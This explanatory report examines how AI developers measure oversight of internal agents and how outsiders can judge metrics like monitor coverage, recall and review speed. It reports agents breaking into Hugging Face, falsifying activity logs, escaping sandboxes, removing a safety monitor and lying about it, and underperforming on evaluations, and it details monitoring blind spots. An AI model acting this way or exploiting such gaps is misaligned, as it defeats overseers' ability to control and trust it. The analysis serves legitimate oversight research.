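# Publishing AI Oversight Metrics and Assessing Claims That Outsiders Cannot Check

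## How developers oversee AI agents and what outsiders can see

Companies that build advanced AI models also use them in-house, often before anyone else can. There the models mostly work as agents, which take a task, write and run code, use other software, and may work for hours with little human direction. Developers watch their agents with monitors, which are automated systems, usually other AI models, that read an agent's activity and flag what looks suspicious. Employees then check some of the flags. An oversight metric is a number describing how far, how well or how fast an organisation watches and restrains its AI systems in this way. Developers publish few such numbers, and outsiders can rarely check them.

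OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released one in March 2026. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it monitored around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with review about 30 minutes after a session. IT Brief UK reported that the system had processed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts, many of them provoked by OpenAI's own testers, and no real session reached the highest severity level.

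A reader learns from the 99.9% figure that software examined nearly every coding session, but not whether the software would have recognised a bad session, who looked at the alerts, or whether that person could have stopped the agent. The March figure may have been accurate, but it left out agents doing anything other than routine coding. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's monitors were not running on that kind of evaluation.

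### One session through the oversight chain

An AI agent's permissions, set before it starts a task, determine which tools, websites, passwords and keys it may use and how much computing power it gets. Agents used inside an AI developer can have very broad permissions. Charnock and colleagues mention access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), production code and safety evaluations, as well as the ability to launch training runs. Developers may also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited connections to other systems, or check its actions one at a time. Google, for example, describes a policy engine that compares each proposed action with set rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

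As the agent works, the company's systems log its instructions, commands, results and, where available, its written reasoning. Every later step depends on this log, which can be incomplete. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

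Running the strongest monitor on everything costs a great deal, so developers tend to use cheap monitors widely and keep expensive ones for riskier work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four such layers. The first uses probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Our engineer's session would skip the probes if it ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that internal Codex traffic goes straight to the second layer, a model that reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. If the reviewing model finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a last automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to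 Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

The timing of monitoring matters as much as its accuracy. In June 2026, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were monitoring coding agents after the fact. A warning could therefore arrive after colleagues had already merged the agent's code. The essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* treats this retrospective review as the minimum to ask for, and real-time systems that can interrupt an agent as the stronger goal.

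Human reviewers may never see a flagged transcript. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and its staff review about 50 of them. They calculate that people therefore look at about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. This small share is not in itself evidence of neglect, because most sessions are presumably harmless and a good filter would discard nearly all of them. But the filter then matters as much as the monitor, and Anthropic has said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps.

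After a monitoring system flags a problem, someone has to act on it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a September 2026 incident in which a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, and the run ended 2.5 hours later, so almost all of the delay came after the review began.

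Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside OpenAI's most advanced training runs, alerts to human responders work only in office hours, and that they are off for internal Codex traffic, even though OpenAI monitors all of it. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell who is in charge of the response. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI built a profile of a generic developer from the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found no named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. Help Net Security, which covered their analysis, adds that someone may well have this role without this being public.

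### Why tests of a released model say little about this

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Definitions differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work at the developer, such as AI research or the production of training data, whether or not customers can also use it. The wider definition is more useful for judging oversight, because a model sold to the public may have far greater permissions inside the company. Internal deployments can be large. In August 2026, Anthropic had approximately 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at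 any one time.

Most outside testing does not cover this activity. Testers usually receive a version of the model through an API, an interface for sending it requests, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model for some time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing at that stage does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. Even a much earlier test would miss the company's permissions, logs and reviewers, which testers cannot observe by questioning the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the internal system may be configured differently from the public one, and that it lacks the public scrutiny that pushes companies to fix visible faults. A released model can therefore have excellent test results even if the company monitors its in-house use poorly.

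AI control refers to measures for preventing serious harm from an AI system even if it acts against its developer's intentions. Alignment concerns whether the model has the aims its developer intended. A company can do well at one and badly at the other, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment separately from sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### Five levels of claim

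The claim "We monitor our agents" can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others, so it helps to sort oversight claims into five levels.

1. A policy exists. OpenAI requires isolation for workloads that execute code written by a model.
2. The measure is in place. Anthropic reports that it runs internal agents with combinations of sandboxing and lists of permitted websites, although only some of the agents are in sandboxes.
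3. The measure operates across a stated scope. OpenAI's 99.9% belongs here. So does its later statement that it monitors every evaluation, every environment with tools and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.
4. The measure catches tested misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with its new monitors switched on. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.
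5. The measure would catch a capable system trying to avoid it. Anthropic has made a partial claim of this kind about the monitoring of its training runs, which it judged robust to single attempts at concealment but not to repeated, adaptive ones. It also considers the second condition unrealistically harsh.

Evidence for one level does not establish the next. A developer can write a rule without building what it requires. A developer can also truthfully say that it uses sandboxes whether they hold a tenth of its agents or all of them. The step from the third level to the fourth is easy to miss because high coverage sounds like success, but a monitor that read every session would have complete coverage even if it never flagged anything.

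In March, OpenAI also reported a result that went beyond coverage. It said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, along with others that employees had not reported. This is evidence that the monitor can detect problems, but it is only a weak test of what the monitor misses, because misbehaviour that escaped both the employees and the monitor would appear in neither count.

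The replay of the Hugging Face incident is better evidence because OpenAI knew what had happened and could check whether its monitors detected it. But OpenAI reconstructed the incident itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. A more fundamental limitation is that recorded agents cannot change their behaviour in response to a new monitor, as a live agent might. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this awareness and whether test results carry over to real use. The fifth level therefore needs evidence from adversaries who know about the monitor and adapt to it, though even these adversaries may be less capable than the system they stand in for.

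A higher level also does not guarantee a lower one. For example, a monitor can do very well in trials but run on only a small part of what the company's agents do.

### Who the outsiders are

The public sees what a company chooses to publish and what journalists and former employees reveal. The most familiar document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards are useful for understanding the model but tend to include little about the company that built it. Pistillo and colleagues object that such reports cover individual models at public release, but not how the developer organises its research or how much of that work it has handed to agents.

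Risk reports, in which developers assess the risks their AI systems pose and the measures against them, address oversight more directly. Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that most high-risk internal use takes place on monitored platforms, but Diario TI found no percentage in the report. METR reviewed the report in October and agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of the safeguards. The low risk is therefore not evidence that the monitoring works. A safety case has a more demanding format, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Readers should be able to see which evidence supports which claim and where evidence is lacking.

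Developers make only some incidents public. By late September 2026, OpenAI had recently disclosed six instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got past monitors or guardrails, and most of these were not public. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the larger one covers two companies and includes behaviour they provoked in safety tests. The cases in it are not known to have caused tangible harm. Outsiders could not tell how OpenAI chose the six instances it disclosed.

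Customers generally see the public material and the contracts and security documents for the product they are buying, which deal more with that product than with the developer's own agents. Investors receive financial information and may negotiate for more, usually in confidence. Neither group necessarily knows how well a monitor works.

Independent researchers can study released models and sometimes test one before release. Regulators may receive documents that the public does not. For example, California requires frontier developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials can question what a summary says, but it does not let them observe the monitoring systems in operation.

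Of all outsiders, contracted assessors normally see the most. An outside assessor is a person or organization, independent of the developer, that examines its systems or practices. A few have now worked inside the companies. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified this.

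The company still sets the terms of such access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that developers keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine and what the public hears. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

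## What oversight metrics measure

Most oversight metrics are shares of a total, so a reader needs to know what the total contains. OpenAI's 99.9%, for example, was a share of internal coding traffic and not of everything its agents did.

Several of the metrics use the same four counts. A monitor either flags or passes each session it examines, and each session is either bad or harmless. A flagged session is a true positive (TP) if it is bad and a false positive (FP) if it is harmless. A passed session is a false negative (FN) if it is bad and a true negative (TN) if it is harmless. Computer security researchers score their detectors the same way, and the formulas below for recall, false positive rate and precision match those in *SoK* (2023), a review of research on detecting intrusions into industrial systems.

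| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | logged sessions that a monitor examines ÷ all sessions |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) |
| Time to flag | time of the flag − time of the action |
| Time to human review | time a person starts reviewing − time of the action |
| Share of flags reviewed | flags that a person examines ÷ all flags |
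| Share of high-risk actions needing prior approval | high-risk actions that cannot run without approval ÷ all high-risk actions |
| Incident count | events in a stated period that meet a stated definition of an incident |

High coverage means that little activity went unexamined, but it doesn't measure how good the examination was. Coverage also depends on the unit counted. If there are 990 sessions of 10 actions each and 10 sessions of 1,000 actions each, a monitor that examines only the shorter sessions covers 99% of sessions but about 50% of actions, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

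Coverage is also a reliable measure of oversight only if the logs are accurate. During the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified some records of their own activity. Charnock and colleagues report that this affected roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed. A monitor could read all of such a transcript and still not learn what the agent had done.

### A million sessions

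Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and 50 of these are truly bad. Coverage is 90%, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. People review every flag and confirm 90% of the true ones. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any real system. On average:

1. The monitor examines 900,000 sessions, including 45 of the 50 bad ones.
2. It flags 36 of those 45.
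3. Reviewers confirm about 32 of the 36.

The share of bad sessions that the company catches is therefore

coverage × recall × share of true flags confirmed = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 64.8%.

On average, 17.6 bad sessions get through. The monitor never examines 5 of them and examines but passes 9, and reviewers wrongly dismiss the other 3.6. The company misses more than a third of the bad sessions even though each of the three percentages is at least 80%.

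Published recall usually describes only the second step. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about offline monitoring, meaning review that happens after an agent has acted. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the sort of harmful action a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a human reviewer, although later filters can discard a flagged transcript. If such a filter dropped three in ten true flags in the example, the company would catch about 23 bad sessions instead of 32, and its published recall would still be 80%.

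GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at either company. It asks for three fractions that outsiders could multiply together: the share of model outputs that the company monitors in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole chain at once. A developer would place known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of its agents' activity and measure the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. In the example, this miss rate would be 35.2%. A single miss rate is harder to make look good than three separate percentages, but it doesn't show which stage needs fixing, so the two proposals work best together.

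### When bad sessions fall outside coverage

The 64.8% holds only if bad sessions are as likely to be covered as any others. If half of the 50 bad sessions fall in the uncovered 10%, the monitor examines only 25 of them and the company catches 18, or 36%. If all 50 fall there, it catches none. Coverage is 90% in each case, and the monitor's recall in tests would still be 80%.

We should expect some clustering, because the activity that a company's monitoring doesn't cover is rarely a random sample. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a monitor that covers almost all internal coding traffic, with the small remainder mainly in custom or local setups. Work in these unusual setups may well carry different risks from routine work. In a pilot assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that the company's internal monitoring entirely missed calls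 to subagents (agents that another agent starts). An agent trying to avoid the monitor would also have a reason to work where it was not running. The clearest real case is the Hugging Face incident, which began in an evaluation that OpenAI's monitors did not cover.

Clustering can also work in the developer's favour. A company that monitors its most powerful agents first might cover only 90% of sessions overall but all 50 bad ones, and it would then catch 36 of them. A developer with 90% coverage could therefore catch anywhere from none of the bad sessions to 72% of them. GovAI recommends breaking coverage down by type of deployment, which narrows this range considerably, especially if the breakdown separates agents that can reach model weights or training systems from those that cannot.

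Even a breakdown can hide differences in quality. The rules for sorting traffic between strong and weak monitors may mistakenly send high-risk activity to a weak one, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and that activity would still count as covered.

### False flags and the people who read them

A low false positive rate shows that the monitor mostly leaves ordinary work alone. But in the example there are 899,955 harmless sessions among those the monitor examines, and 0.1% of them is about 900. The monitor therefore produces roughly 936 flags, of which 36 are true:

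precision = 36 ÷ (36 + 900) ≈ 3.8%.

A reviewer who opens a flag at random has about a 4% chance of finding something bad, even though the monitor passes 99.9% of harmless sessions, because bad sessions are rare. Ignoring that rarity is known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000, arguing that a detector of rare attacks needs a very low false alarm rate as well as high recall. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, the company in the example would have 9,000 false flags and a precision of 0.4%.

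Detectors for AI agents have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an agent. One scored 0.879 on AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks bad cases above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of the runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Bad sessions in the million-session example are 400 times rarer than those attacks. In these tests, precision also depended as much on what the harmless runs were like as on how rare the attacks were, so a monitor's precision on one company's traffic may not carry over to another's.

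A test set can make a monitor's precision look much better than it is on real traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision and recall can mislead if the test set contains an inflated share of bad cases. On a test set of 50 bad and 50 harmless sessions, the example's monitor would flag about 40 of the bad ones and almost none of the harmless ones. Its precision would be above 99%, compared with 4% on real traffic.

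Developers should report the false positive rate alongside recall, because they can raise recall simply by making the monitor flag more sessions. A monitor that flagged every session would have perfect recall. In the million-session example, even a monitor that flagged 5% of harmless sessions would produce about 45,000 false flags a month.

Low precision can be acceptable. Checking all 936 flags at ten minutes each would take 156 hours, or about a month for one person, which is a modest amount of work for finding 32 serious problems. High precision can be a worse sign. A monitor that flagged only five blatant cases, all of them truly bad, would have 100% precision but catch only 11% of the bad sessions it examined.

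A high share of flags reviewed shows that people can keep up with the flags, but it doesn't show how carefully they look. A low share is harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers in the example have time for only 50 of the 936 flags. If they choose at random, they will see about two of the 36 bad sessions. If a good filter puts the worst cases at the top, they could see all 36. The share reviewed is 5.3% either way, so the filter needs a separate test. Anthropic's reviewers depend on their filters far more heavily, because they see only about 50 of some 100,000 weekly flags.

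### Speed and prior approval

Oversight that finds a problem too late can't prevent the harm. A short time to flag shows that the automated part of the system responds quickly, and a short time to human review shows that someone looks soon afterwards, but neither shows how soon anyone stops the agent. Pistillo and colleagues therefore add a third interval, from review to mitigation, which accounted for almost all of the delay in the September incident at OpenAI.

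An average response time can hide the delays that matter most. If reviewers open 95 flags within ten minutes and leave five over a weekend, the median is ten minutes or less, but the agents behind the other five have two days to act before anyone looks. The slowest cases are more informative, particularly for agents with broad permissions. The acceptable delay depends on what the agent can do in the meantime.

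All time-based metrics also leave out the worst failures. In the example, the 14 bad sessions that the monitor never flags have no time to flag, so the average excludes them. A developer could improve its average by switching off a slow monitor that was catching difficult cases.

Review times can change quickly in an emergency, so a figure from a quiet month is of little use in predicting them. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. They accept that reviewers would probably speed up, though it is unclear by how much. They suggest that governments could treat a sudden increase in review times as a warning sign.

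Prior approval avoids the delay because agents need permission before they act. If a large share of high-risk actions need approval, agents must ask before taking most of the dangerous steps on the company's list. But a company that requires approval for 80 of 100 kinds of high-risk action could reach 100% by removing the other 20 from its list. Pistillo and colleagues note that the automated classifiers companies use to block risky actions stop only what someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories and add exceptions. Blocking one action also doesn't stop the agent from looking for another way to get the same result.

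The metric doesn't show whether a person or another AI model gives the approval, or whether the approver thinks about it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure doesn't show how often a developer's staff would approve a bad proposal, but it is high enough to make the question worth testing. To test it, Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and reporting how many of the flawed ones people override.

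### Estimating recall with seeded tests

Recall is harder to measure than coverage because its formula includes false negatives, and nobody knows how many bad sessions a monitor has missed in ordinary traffic. Checking a random sample of the sessions the monitor passed would hardly help. In the example, the monitor passes about 899,000 sessions and nine of them are bad, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one.

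Developers get around this with seeded tests, in which they place known examples of misbehaviour among ordinary activity to see whether oversight catches them. The tester writes or generates a transcript containing a harmful action, puts it through the same monitor as everything else, and records whether the monitor flags it. Estimated recall is the number of seeded cases flagged divided by the number examined. If the case continues through the filters to a reviewer who does not know it is a test, the test also measures those stages.

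*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows why researchers need such cases. The researchers were building scanners to find faults in tests of AI agents, but their transcripts contained few clear violations, so they altered task environments and prompts to produce more. They used this synthetic material to develop the scanners but not in the final evaluation, so their performance figures do not depend on how realistic the material was. A developer whose monitor looks for very rare sabotage can seldom keep synthetic cases out of the final evaluation.

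Other industries test their human checkers in this way. Pistillo and colleagues note that American airport security officers see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has seeded failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for the human reviewers who come after the automated ones. Of the figures in the million-session example, a real company would therefore be least likely to have evidence for the 90% confirmation rate.

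The result of a seeded test depends on how realistic the cases are. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of crude sabotage and 30% of subtle sabotage. If nine in ten seeded cases are crude, its measured recall will be 88.5%. If nine in ten real attempts are subtle, its true recall will be 36.5%. Running more tests with the same mix of cases will make the measured figure more precise but no closer to the true one. GovAI also says that results from synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. Developers can't easily establish this in advance, because they have few real attacks to copy and the most worrying ones would come from models more capable than those they have studied.

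Detection rates can fall even without such a large mismatch. In the study of hijacked agents, the researchers set one detector's threshold to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68.2% on the test data.

Sampling error adds to this. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 independent seeded cases, a 95% confidence interval for its recall on that kind of case runs from about 71% to 87%. In the million-session example, the monitor would catch between 29 and 35 of the 50 bad sessions.

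A perfect score has a limit as well. Suppose the monitor misses none of 100 independent tests. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)^100. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

After 100 tests without a miss, a miss rate of up to about 3% remains plausible for that kind of test. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a developer needs about 300 tests without a miss to bring it below 1%, and 1,000 to bring it to about 0.3%. The tests must also be independent. One hundred rewordings of the same attack are closer to one test than to 100, because a monitor that detects the first will probably detect the rest.

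*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) contains a real example of a misleading zero. The researchers calculated that a program choosing steps at random should succeed at one type of task once in 70 attempts. It never succeeded in 256 independent attempts, a result that had only about a 2.5% chance of happening. They did not treat the zero as proof that success was impossible, because they had worked out the true rate mathematically, which no one can do for a monitor's miss rate.

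### When the model recognises the test

AI systems often behave differently in a test than at other times, which the calculations so far have not taken into account. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that they typically know when someone is testing them and behave better as a result.

An agent that recognises when it is being tested can distort two kinds of estimate. If a developer counts how often the agent misbehaves in a test environment, the count may be too low. If the developer instructs the agent to attempt sabotage to see whether a monitor notices, the agent may make a weaker attempt than it could, and the monitor's measured recall will then be too high. Charnock and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted, could deliberately underperform on evaluations in ways that even monitors designed to detect this missed. The finding doesn't show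 that the model does so unprompted.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by giving the monitor a finished transcript, so that no live agent can react to the test. But the monitor is usually an AI model too, and it may notice that the transcript looks artificial. Pistillo and colleagues warn that both AI models and human reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so seeded tests plausibly overstate how much oversight catches in real use. Readers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the published recall, because the size of the effect may vary between models and between tests.

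*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the monitor outside the agent's control loop, so that the agent never receives the monitor's findings and has less chance to learn from them. The drawback is that the findings then cannot directly correct the agent's behaviour. The agent may still work out that it is being observed, so the paper says the controls must work even if the agent changes its behaviour to evade monitoring.

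### What zero incidents can mean

An incident count includes only the events that a company found and chose to classify as incidents. One company may count every attempt to leave a sandbox, while another may count only the attempts that did damage.

Even with a fixed definition, the count depends on both how often agents misbehave and how often anyone notices. Suppose there are five bad sessions in a year and oversight catches each one independently with probability d. The chance of recording no incidents is (1 − d)^5. At the 64.8% detection rate from the million-session example, this is about 0.5%, so a zero would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five bad sessions. At a 10% detection rate, it is 59%, so a company with oversight this poor would honestly report zero more often than not.

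A published incident count leaves out incidents that have not yet been discovered. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported cyber incidents in its own testing that initially went undetected.

A count of zero incidents is therefore informative only alongside coverage and seeded-test results for the same activity and period. Changes in the count over time also need to be read with those results, because if a company doubles its detection rate while its agents behave as before, its incident count will roughly double.

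## What developers have published about their oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic have published some figures on how much their monitors flag and how quickly people respond. Neither has published how much misbehaviour gets past its whole system of monitors and reviewers. Google DeepMind has published targets for its oversight, but no measurements against them.

### OpenAI's March 2026 figures

OpenAI released *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* in March 2026, after five months of monitoring. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, and it received everything the coding agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI graded alerts by severity. According to IT Brief UK, the highest grade was for rare and serious misalignment, such as an agent coherently scheming against the company. OpenAI's safety oversight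 and security incident teams handled the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts.

OpenAI gave the number of monitored sessions only as tens of millions, which could mean anything from 10 million to 100 million. If its 99.9% coverage figure refers to sessions, and coverage was constant over the five months, about 10,000 to 100,000 sessions went unmonitored, at least ten times the number of moderate alerts. OpenAI said that the gap in coverage came mainly from custom and local setups and that it was working to close it.

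Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figures that 0.001% to 0.01% of sessions went to people for review. A share this low could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehaviour.

The post did not report recall on real traffic. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* quotes OpenAI as saying it "can't confidently quantify false-negative rates" on that traffic without dedicated tests. The lack of any top-severity alert is therefore weak evidence that no agent schemed. OpenAI also acknowledged that a monitor good at catching obvious problems could miss subtler ones, and that future models might be harder to judge from their reasoning and actions.

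To fill this gap, OpenAI planned to estimate recall on sessions that testers had deliberately made hard to catch, and to test whether a monitor might collude with the agent it was watching. Collusion is a natural worry when both models come from the same company. OpenAI also listed reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

### OpenAI's response times and later disclosures

Pistillo and colleagues understand the 30-minute figure in OpenAI's March post as the time within which the monitor reviews a finished session, not the time OpenAI takes to deal with a problem. From OpenAI's later report on the Hugging Face incident, they infer that staff are separately expected either to dismiss an alert quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. Even if the monitor and staff both met these limits, an agent could do something harmful early in a three-hour session and nobody would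 intervene until about four hours after the session started.

OpenAI missed the second limit in the September 2026 training-run incident, when the run continued for 2.5 hours after a person began reviewing the alert. This single incident may not be typical, but it is more informative than a stated response time because OpenAI published when each step happened.

OpenAI has published accounts of other incidents that reflect badly on its oversight, some in a series of misalignment reports on its website. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it. Such reports show that a kind of failure can happen, but outsiders can't calculate how often it happens from them without knowing how many similar cases OpenAI found and how many it missed.

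Since March, OpenAI has extended its coverage claims to the evaluations and training runs of its most capable models. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI's wider claim about frontier models still covers only "most" deployment settings. To judge how much this exception matters, readers would need to know which settings are left out and what agents can do in them.

### Anthropic's flags and reviews

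Anthropic reports a much busier monitor. Most of its figures come from its August 2026 risk report and a September post on the pace of AI development, which Pistillo and colleagues combine. The monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, or one or two in every thousand. Anthropic doesn't publish the total, but these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

Ranking OpenAI and Anthropic by the share of activity their staff review would mean little. OpenAI's March figures imply a share at least ten times as large as Anthropic's. But OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months work out at about 45 a week, close to the 50 or so transcripts people review each week at Anthropic. The shares differ because Anthropic's total is much larger. The companies may also define a session or transcript differently, and OpenAI's figures are several months older.

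The companies differ more clearly in speed. Anthropic reports that reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the transcript, and within a few days early in a deployment. That may be fast enough to notice a pattern of bad behaviour and correct the model, but it is far too slow to stop an agent mid-task. Anthropic's other safeguards, such as sandboxes and blocked actions, would have to stop the agent.

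These numbers are only for Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company hasn't published a coverage percentage. Its results on synthetic attacks provide evidence about the monitors' recall, which OpenAI's March post did not.

Anthropic has disclosed some weaknesses in its oversight. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it warned that teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand, or rely on the model's help with work that affects the integrity of its own evaluations. According to METR's October review, Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable monitoring. These disclosures help readers judge the weekly figures, because a human check is less useful if the reviewer can't follow the work, and a monitor's recall is irrelevant to sessions in which it isn't running.

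In a November 2026 filing for its planned share listing, Anthropic said it was considering a requirement that humans review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more research. Pistillo and colleagues note that the company has not said which decisions. This is not yet a policy, so outsiders cannot measure how well Anthropic follows it.

Both companies publish more detailed figures on how much work their agents do. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges and "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that the model completes most of a task while people supervise and approve the result. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures show how much work there is to oversee, but not how well people oversee it. Anthropic's definition of "leads" includes human supervision but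 doesn't specify how carefully people do it.

### Google's targets

Google DeepMind has been more explicit than either company about what it intends to measure. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) describe how the company plans to guard against its own agents. They don't believe current models are strategic or severely misaligned, but they assume as a precaution that some agents may be working against the company. Google DeepMind plans to make its defences stricter as models get better at evading detection and carrying out attacks.

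For monitoring that takes place after an agent acts, they plan to track three metrics:

- Coverage of internal agent traffic should rise from a small representative sample to about 99% as the potential for harm grows.
- Recall has no numerical target, but the system should catch "virtually all egregious harms".
- Time-to-response runs from a flag to its investigation. The target falls from one week to 24 hours or less.

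Once models are able to cause severe damage, such as by copying themselves outside the company, Phuong and colleagues want systems that intervene before an action takes effect. These systems should cover more than 99% of internal agent traffic. Their recall is the fraction of attacks they block.

The coverage target starts low because a sample can reveal repeated misbehaviour. Phuong and colleagues calculate that if a company examines a random 25% of its traffic, and an agent makes more than 15 attempts at an attack, there is a 99% chance that the monitor examines at least one of them:

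1 − 0.75^16 ≈ 0.99.

But the monitor can also miss an attempt that it examines. If its recall were 80%, it would catch each attempt with a probability of only 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the agent would have to make 21 attempts before the chance of catching at least one reached 99%. Sampling is therefore reasonable when each attempt does little damage and the company can reverse it. It would be a poor defence against a single catastrophic act, which would have a 75% chance of going unexamined.

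Google's time-to-response also excludes the time before the flag. If a monitor took six days to examine a session and staff investigated the flag 23 hours later, the company would meet its 24-hour target almost seven days after the agent acted. Anthropic counts its week from the transcript, so readers can't compare the two companies' time periods directly.

The plan for measuring recall is more demanding than anything the three companies have reported doing across all their internal traffic. Testers would take a model similar to the one they are worried about and instruct it to attempt many kinds of misbehaviour in an isolated copy of the company's working environment. For models that know about oversight, a team with access to the monitor would search for attacks the monitor misses. Results from the first exercise would support a claim at the fourth of the five levels, that oversight catches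 tested misbehaviour. Results from the second could support a claim at the fifth level, that oversight would catch a capable system trying to avoid it. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how to validate some later defences, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

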